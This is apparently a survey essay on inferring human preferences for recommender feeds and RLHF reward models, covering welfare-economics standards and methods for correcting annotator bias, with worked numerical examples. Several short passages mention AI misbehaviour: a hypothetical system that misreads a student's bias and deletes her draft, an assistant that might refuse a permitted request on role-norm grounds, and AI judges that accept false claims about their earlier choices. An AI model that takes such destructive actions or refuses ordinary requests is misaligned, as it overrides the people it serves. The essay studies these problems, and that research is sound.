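The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People can therefore endorse a one-sided feed on reflection, and a platform that followed their stated preferences might show them even more of what they already believe.

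A small change to the ranking greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. When several tweets had the same score, the researchers put those without hostility first instead of choosing at random. This rule also added an aim that didn't come from the users' answers. The study used only 20 tweets per person, about half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform that could draw on all its tweets might get different results. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side if there were more of them.

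The audit measured preferences for single tweets, so it doesn't show whether anyone spent too long on the site. Ana could truthfully say "yes" to every post and still regret the two hours she spent reading them. Anyone who follows her stated preferences therefore still has to choose between what she says about the posts and what she says about the evening.

### What she would want if she were fully informed

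Many welfare economists want to judge how well someone's life is going by her own preferences rather than by an expert's. Thoma (2020) asks how they can keep to this anti-paternalist ideal when people choose differently in different contexts for no apparent reason. If Ana's behaviour supports both 40 minutes and two hours, anyone who picks one for her risks imposing a view of how she should live.

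In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi proposes following a person's informed preferences, which are those she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. If Ron knew the medical facts, he would ask for medicine A, so A is what he prefers in the sense that matters for his welfare.

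Ana's case is more like Harsanyi's example of a drug addict who knows the facts and still can't resist. Harsanyi thinks we should accept the addict's own considered judgment. If the addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he is serious by seeking medical help, then that is his real preference, even if he seldom has the willpower to act on it. If he decides just as carefully that he would be better off continuing, we have to accept that.

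By this standard, Ana's wish counts for more than her scrolling if she has thought about what she gives up by spending the two hours that way and acts on her wish, for example by setting a time limit. It counts for less if she expresses it only because people are expected to regret their screen time. Harsanyi excludes preferences that people claim to have, or persuade themselves they have, because these seem sophisticated. He also excludes compulsions such as repeated handwashing.

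Nobody can observe informed preferences directly. A developer could show Ana how she spent the past month, give her time to think, ask what she wants and then see whether she acts on her answer. But he would have to decide how much information is enough, and her answer may depend on when he asks. Harsanyi uses only the person's present preferences, so if Ana carefully decides in the afternoon on 40 minutes, and at ten in the evening just as carefully decides to continue, his standard supports a different plan at each time.

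Harsanyi answers the charge of paternalism by making Ana's own judgment the standard. This works well when she has given that judgment, but someone else who has to estimate it can mistake their own opinion for what she would think if she were wiser. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi acknowledges that we often lack reliable information about people's true preferences. He also gives free personal choice a value of its own, V, so that an option with a worse outcome is still permissible if V makes up the difference. He was objecting to moral rules that govern every detail of life, but by the same reasoning, an app that locked Ana out after 40 minutes would be justified only if it improved her evening by more than V.

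Another objection is that Harsanyi should have gone further. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that his reasons for replacing actual preferences with informed ones imply that only happiness ultimately matters. We would then ask how Ana felt during and after the two hours, whatever she preferred. The paper accepts that satisfying people's preferences may usually be better in practice. Harsanyi replies to happiness theories in general that people also want things outside their own minds, such as real achievements, and would not accept a convincing illusion of them.

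### Counting only choices that don't conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences by ranking option A above option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. If she sometimes chooses A and sometimes B when both are available, their rule doesn't rank one above the other.

Suppose that when Ana plans her evening in the afternoon, she chooses 40 minutes of scrolling over two hours, but in the evening she chooses two hours. She never chooses four hours when either of the others is available. The rule ranks both 40 minutes and two hours above four hours, but it doesn't rank them against each other. A platform could therefore use it to reject four hours, but not to choose between 40 minutes and two hours.

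Her regret doesn't affect this result because the rule uses only choices. Paying for a program that blocks the app after 40 minutes would count as a choice, but so would switching that program off.

Unlike ordinary revealed preferences, these rankings can't form a cycle if her choices include one from all the options together. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, she could never choose any of them when all three were available. But she has to choose one, so at least one of the three rankings must be wrong. Her inconsistent choices therefore still give a consistent ranking, though it may be incomplete.

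To apply the rule, a developer needs to see people choose between the same options in many settings, such as at different times of day and with autoplay on and off. Each new setting can remove an existing ranking of two options, but can't restore one already removed. If the rule is applied literally, one accidental tap is enough to remove a ranking. In a Bradley–Terry model with a finite β, every option has some chance of winning, so with unlimited data the rule would rank nothing. The developer would have to set a frequency below which choices are ignored.

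This approach has a strong defense against the charge of paternalism. Bernheim and Rangel describe it as the most discerning welfare criterion that never overrules choice. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a paper by Bernheim, adds that it requires no unverifiable assumptions about what people are ultimately trying to achieve.

The more serious objection is that the rule gives no answer exactly when Ana's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel concede that it is "not universally discerning" but say that it allows principled refinements. We might, for example, ignore choices that Ana made because she misunderstood a setting. That seems reasonable, and it could settle some conflicts. But if we ignored her evening choices because she was tired, we would be deciding that she judges better when she plans in the afternoon, which the rule gives us no reason to think.

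### Whether there is a true preference to recover

So far, we have assumed that Ana has a coherent set of preferences, or at least makes some coherent choices. To find such preferences, behavioural economists usually treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), criticises this approach for implicitly picturing a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose true preferences we could recover by removing the shell.

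Ana's case shows why the picture might be wrong. If she thought a post would take one minute and it took ten, we could learn something about what she wants by correcting the error. But suppose she makes no such error, and finds scrolling more attractive when she is tired and an early night more attractive when she is rested. Correct reasoning doesn't determine how tired she should be when she decides. There may then be no fact about how long she truly wants to scroll, and more data would not reveal one.

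This challenges Harsanyi's standard, because a fully informed Ana might still want different things in different moods. It also raises the question of whether people have the reflective self that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, which has a definite value for every post. Their model may still predict behaviour well, but that wouldn't prove that such a self exists or that a platform should serve it.

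One reply is that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases its defence of purification on structural rationality, as distinct from procedural rationality. Roughly, structural rationality concerns whether someone's attitudes fit together, and procedural rationality concerns how she reasons. We could then look for a coherent version of Ana's attitudes without claiming that it was already inside her. But there may be several coherent versions. Ana would become more coherent if she gave up scrolling, or if she gave up thinking that she shouldn't scroll.

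Sugden's alternative is to stop trying to work out what is best for people. According to Collins's *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, he wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to. For Ana's app, this might mean offering several feeds and a time limit she can use or ignore. The designer would need to know which options people would accept, but not which of Ana's preferences is the true one.

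Letting users change the default avoids paternalism better than Harsanyi's standard does, because nobody has to decide what Ana would want if she were wiser. But every feed has to put some post first, and many people never change the default, so whoever chooses it still needs some other basis for the choice.

### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role instead of aiming to satisfy the user's preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should be a good assistant, which doesn't necessarily mean doing whatever the user prefers at the time.

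People's judgments still matter as evidence about the standards. When an annotator marks one answer as less harmful than another, she is applying a standard of harmlessness, and the developer uses her judgment to teach the system an approximation of that standard. On this view, RLHF doesn't recover a "true reward function" in anyone's head. The view could also explain why a developer might reject a flattering answer that users rate highly, since someone can enjoy flattery and still think a good adviser wouldn't offer it.

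For Ana, we would ask what a good recommender does. If its role is like a librarian's, it should help her find what she came for without trying to keep her there longer. If its role is more like an entertainer's, holding her attention is part of the job. To learn such standards, a developer could ask people how well a system performed its role instead of which output they liked, and could also consult people who do similar work.

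The proposal is most useful for roles with well-established standards, such as those in medicine and law. Social media feeds have existed for only about two decades, and people disagree about what they are for. The developer would therefore face a disagreement about norms instead of a conflict between Ana's preferences, and combining people's answers would raise the same problems as before.

Role norms could also be paternalistic, since an assistant might refuse Ana's request because a good assistant wouldn't grant it. A defender of role norms can reply that respecting a client's decisions is one of those norms. A good human assistant might remind Ana that she wanted an early night, but wouldn't take away her phone. This norm limits what the system may do, but doesn't settle how often it should remind her.

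Some features are acceptable under all of these standards. For example, the app could let Ana set a time limit in the afternoon and lift it in the evening. She gains an option, nobody overrules her, and the developer learns something about her considered judgment. The standards differ on how hard the limit should be to lift. If Ana has thought carefully and wants a limit that she can't remove until morning, Harsanyi's standard supports giving it to her. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't determine whether she should have it if she regularly tries to remove it at ten o'clock.

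## Correcting for bias when collecting and fitting data

Once a developer has decided which of a person's judgments should count, she can reduce bias when she collects them, when she fits a utility to them, and when the finished system acts on that utility. She should start with collection, because fitting cannot correct some biases in the data. For example, if she always shows the same answer on the left, no fitting method can later separate a preference for that answer from a habit of clicking on the left.

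### Asking better questions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's judgments by changing the display, the training people received or the question they were asked. They conclude that feedback depends on the interface as well as on people's preferences. Survey researchers have long had the same problem, and developers can borrow their methods.

Randomising the order of the answers takes almost no effort and reduces position bias. Suppose Ana's utility for answer A is 0.5 higher than for B, but coming first adds 0.8 to an answer's appeal. If A always comes first, she picks it 79% of the time and its fitted advantage is 1.3. If the order is random, she picks A 79% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. Her overall rate is then 61%, which gives a fitted advantage of 0.43, close to the true 0.5. A large difference in how often people pick an answer when it comes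 first rather than second suggests that they are satisficing, which means settling for the first answer that seems good enough.

Repeating items uses more of the budget, and it works only if labelling doesn't itself change annotators' minds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists whether it does as an open question. If annotators agree with themselves more and more as a project goes on, they may be learning a house style.

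Someone has to decide whether two wordings of a question are equivalent, which is hard for questions about values. When the wording changes the answers, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question and treating the existing answers with caution.

Letting annotators say they have no preference keeps guesses out of the data. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators have no opinion and click at random, while the other 60 choose A 80% of the time. A wins 68% of comparisons, and its fitted advantage is 0.75. If those 40 opt out instead, the fitted advantage rises to 1.39. "Equally good" and "I can't say" should be separate buttons, since only the first is evidence that the utilities are close. Tired annotators may use either one to avoid work, so developers should worry if opting out becomes more common towards the end of a shift.

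These methods can all miss differences in how people interpret the instructions, such as what they take "helpful" to mean. To detect such differences, a developer needs several items that annotators judge by the same standard, and some information about the annotators. If two groups agree about most replies but disagree about those that are kind but vague, they may mean different things by "helpful". The developer should then fix the instructions before considering a separate reward model for each group.

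### Stating the context

Annotators also disagree because they imagine different users. When someone asks why the sky is blue, a student may want the physics, while a five-year-old needs a comparison with a flashlight. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, who used this example in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), proposed stating or inferring the context before judging the answers in that context.

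The error in an estimated utility difference is provably at most the model's error when given the correct context, plus the change in its estimate caused by using the wrong context. Suppose a simple answer's utility is 2 higher than the alternative's for a child, and the model estimates this difference as 1.5 for a child and −1 for a student. If the user is a child, the child estimate is off by 0.5, while the student estimate is off by 3, of which 2.5 comes from the wrong context.

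To test whether models use the context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. A model that ignored the context would be right half the time. An existing reward model was right 87% of the time when the context was a short criterion and 75% when it described the user's situation. Further training on such examples raised these figures to 98% and 96%.

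Models can still ignore instructions. When the researchers told the existing reward model that answers should be nonsense and ratings random, it kept choosing the originally preferred answer in 81% of comparisons on one benchmark. The retrained model did so in 54%, close to the 50% expected from random ratings. Developers can run the same check on their own models.

The main difficulty is obtaining the context. When GPT-4 inferred a context for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the prompt and the two answers, the retrained model's accuracy rose only from 77% to 78%. Accuracy reached 91% when GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, but a context written with that information can reveal the choice.

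In later work, people wrote the context. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators wrote evaluation criteria, and three of them then judged each item by those criteria. The researchers discarded 23% of items because the criteria were invalid and another 15% because the judgments conflicted. This removed more than a third of the items, even though all three annotators were doctoral students in computer science with detailed guidelines. Discarding the conflicts also hides how often annotators disagree when they apply the same written criterion.

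The first four rows of this checklist follow Ghafouri and colleagues:

| Test | Problem it can detect |
|---|---|
| Repeat items in a later session | Non-attitudes |
| Use equivalent wordings | Constructed preferences |
| Randomise the order | Satisficing |
| Ask several questions about one standard and compare groups | Different readings of the instructions |
| Offer "I can't say" | Forced guesses |
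| State the context, then change it | Hidden assumptions about the user |

An annotator can pass all these tests and still be biased. If she likes being agreed with, she may choose the answer that agrees with her every time, regardless of order or wording. A developer needs some account of that bias to correct for it.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer what a person wants together with her biases and beliefs. In their main example, Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, even though another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. A perfect planner would not take this route, whether she wanted the café or a doughnut.

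Hyperbolic discounting can explain it. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 6, and she divides each value by 1 plus the number of steps to get there:

| | Closer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/5 = 1.2 | 6/6 = 1.0 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| One step from the shop on the way | – | 6/2 = 3.0 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

She sets off for the café because it has the highest value at the start, but gives in when the doughnuts are one step away. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee giving in. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes would take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop.

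We can also infer her values from her route. If a doughnut is worth 6 and she discounts in this way, the café must be worth more than 9.6, or she would have gone to the closer doughnut shop. It must be worth less than 12, or she would have walked on. So we infer that she values the café more, although she ate a doughnut. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would have to treat part of her route as a random mistake.

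Evans and colleagues' program does this for many possible people at once. Each possible person has utilities, a strength of discounting, a level of noise and beliefs about which shops are open, and is either naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The program calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed route, then updates that person's probability by Bayes' rule, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Several explanations usually remain plausible. For example, Alice may not have known about the closer shop, or she may like the second one better.

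The researchers compared the program's inferences with people's intuitions. In one test, the observed person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and the program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed, which is too close to half to be strong evidence. In another test, people wrote explanations of a route, and the three most common kinds were also the three that the program rated highest. This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but people's guesses about someone's preferences may be wrong too.

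The method takes a lot of work and computation because someone has to list the possible biases and the program has to work through every combination. It is probably failing if it needs a lot of noise to explain what a person does, or if its estimate of the person's discounting changes greatly from one task to the next. When the list is right, a bias can even make preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues give an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever she wants, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals where that reward is.

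### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that wrongly attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

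One way to correct for bias is to learn the planner, the process by which a person turns her reward function into actions. In one study, researchers trained a neural network to predict what a person would do, given a map and a reward function. Because data alone can't separate the planner from the reward, they had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that they knew her reward in some tasks or that her planning was close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and the reward together.

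They tested the method on simulated people in small grid worlds, with 8,000 demonstrations for each kind of person. Some were short-sighted, for example, and others overconfident. The table shows how much of the best possible reward a system earned, on average, when it planned with the inferred one:

| Method | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% |
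| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn both, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learn both from scratch | 3% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was a poor planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program earned 98% and the learned planner earned 87%. When simulated people had biases but no random noise, the exact program still earned 88% to 99%, even though it wrongly assumed they were unbiased. The planner learned from known rewards earned 81% to 92%. But the exact program did very badly when people were noisy, and earned only 9% for those who were noisy but otherwise unbiased.

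The last row of the table also shows why failure can be hard to notice. The network that learned everything from scratch inferred almost worthless rewards, but it best predicted what people would do when the walls moved. For a perfect planner, it predicted 72% of actions, compared with 64% for the network that started from a perfect planner. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that a developer has found the right reward. She also needs some tasks where she knows what people want.

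### Giving suspicious labels less weight

Instead of modelling how a bias works, a developer can try to recognise the labels it has affected. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model for the probability D that a bias influenced the annotator's choice. They then give each comparison its own rationality parameter:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

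Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. If k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05. This method acts on the labels before fitting, whereas the agreement penalty acts on the fitted reward.

Suppose three out of four labels favour a biased answer over a correct one. If β is 1 for every label, the biased answer scores 1.1 higher. If the judge gives the labels favouring the biased answer a D of 0.8 and the others 0.2, the correct answer scores about 2.6 higher, even though only a minority of labels favour it. If the judge swaps these values, the biased answer's lead grows to about 4.9.

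Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke known biases. In one, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers created labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four, then trained a reward model and a language model on them. On the larger dataset, with 2,900 test questions, the results were:

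| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Biased labels, β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| Biased labels, β set by the judge | 67.6% |

On a smaller dataset, the method reached 49%, compared with about 10% when β was fixed. It beat the untrained model by 8 points, but this could be due to chance because the test had only 21 questions. When β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, and not on the judge's assessment of the annotator's choice, the method did no better than a fixed β because it also discounted careful answers.

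These are large effects, but the weighting was steeper than in the worked example. On the larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a D of 0.8 gives a weight of about six in a million. The method therefore nearly deleted the labels that the judge rated poorly.

Simulated labels also made the task easier than it would be with real annotators. Every question had a known correct answer, and the researchers used such answers to choose k and θ and to adjust the judge on 20 examples of each bias. Nobody has such answers for questions like whether a reply to a grieving user is too gentle. The results also depended on how often the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers calculated that the weights would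 still help more than they harm if the judge's accuracy were close to chance, but they didn't train models with such a judge.

The method assumes that people have true preferences underneath their biases, which critics of preference purification deny. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. To check for this, a developer could show annotators a sample of their discounted labels along with the judge's objections. If most annotators stand by their choices, the judge may be overruling their preferences instead of correcting mistakes.

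### Differences that annotators don't notice

Some labels are unreliable because the annotator missed something. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

η + β Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, β is the attention this particular comparison gets, and η is a default such as a liking for the first answer. An even split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better for reasons few people notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden.

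Suppose one of two answers about a medicine contains a dangerous dose, and 52% of annotators choose the safe one. The usual fit gives the safe answer a utility advantage of only 0.08. But the true advantage, Δ, could be 4 if the annotators' attention, β, is 0.02, because the choice rate depends only on the product βΔ. Xing derives the minimum number of labels needed to tell which answer is better. With an error rate of 5%, that minimum is about 500 here, but it would be six if annotators were ten times as attentive.

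Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most people choose the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because the difference is obvious. If each pair is compared 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, with utilities of about 0.99 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C.

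Xing proves that a more flexible model wouldn't solve this, because any set of rewards fits the same labels if we choose suitable defaults. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help either.

Evidence from real votes is suggestive. Among 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single score per chatbot could produce it. Chance would give about 2.5%, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. But the misfit was tiny, and no longer significant at the 5% level when Xing counted ties as half a win each. Pooling people with different tastes could also produce the cyclic variation.

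Sun and colleagues proposed using response times to measure how strongly someone prefers an answer. Xing later tested the idea with data from 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times carried information about the size of the difference that single choices almost entirely lacked. However, all the relevant evidence was on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show that response times can reveal a problem nobody noticed. Someone who misses a dangerous dose in an answer, for example, may still judge that answer quickly.

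A more direct test is to give some annotators extra time or a list of claims to check. If votes for the safe answer rise from 52% to 80%, annotators had been missing a difference between the answers. Testing every comparison this way is too expensive, but Xing advises being especially suspicious of even splits where safety is at stake.

### Keeping more than one utility

When the data support several explanations, a system can keep them all. Suppose an assistant that orders Alice's lunch thinks there is a 60% chance that the café is worth 10 to her and doughnuts 6, and a 40% chance that the café is worth 4 and doughnuts 8. The café has the higher average, 7.6 to 6.8. If the assistant asked her first, it could order whichever she prefers, for an average of 9.2. Asking is worthwhile if the interruption lowers her utility by less than 1.6. If it can't ask, it could cautiously choose something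 acceptable under both explanations, such as a soup worth 7 in either case.

A reward model can also estimate its uncertainty about a single comparison. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that reads a few examples of a preference and estimates a distribution for the probability that one answer beats another. Two such distributions could both average 60%, one with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the other with 5. An ordinary reward model gives the same score difference in both cases, although additional examples would help much more in the first.

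Christiano and colleagues found with their video clips that asking people about the cases on which candidate utility models disagree most doesn't always help. A developer can check whether a model's uncertainty is realistic by seeing whether people choose an answer 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%. But if all the models are fitted to the same biased labels, they may give the same wrong answer, and a system that chooses questions by disagreement won't ask about that case.

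### Replacing annotators with AI judges and rubrics

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers, often with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. This removes human fatigue and haste from the judging, but people still have to decide what counts as good.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on legal questions. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote the rubrics, fixed rules or a language model scored the answers, and an annotator then checked each resulting preference against the rubric. The benchmark includes only the pairs on which the annotator and the automatic score agreed. This makes the labels more consistent but removes the cases most likely to show that a rubric is wrong.

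For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators recorded which of two answers they preferred, what private information each one leaked or what it left out, and why. In one version of the reward, an AI judge reads these notes before scoring new answers to the same prompt. The median prompt had notes from two people, so the judge may apply two annotators' views to every answer the system tries for that prompt.

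A rubric must also determine the judge's score. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) checks this by scoring answers with and without a written criterion. Suppose a judge told to reward cited sources prefers one answer by 3 points, and a judge without that instruction prefers it by 2.5. The criterion then explains little of the preference, which may come from length or style. The check can't show whether citations should be rewarded.

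AI judges also have their own weaknesses, such as accepting false claims about what they chose earlier. Asking the same judge again won't correct a mistake it always makes, or an error in the rubric, since the judge applies the rubric to every answer.

The advantage of a rubric is that other people can read it and object, which is harder with thousands of quick clicks whose reasons nobody recorded. But outsiders can read it only if the developer publishes it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that outsiders have few ways to check whether a model behaves as the annotators' instructions intended. OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, but not how that description becomes instructions for the people and models that judge the answers.
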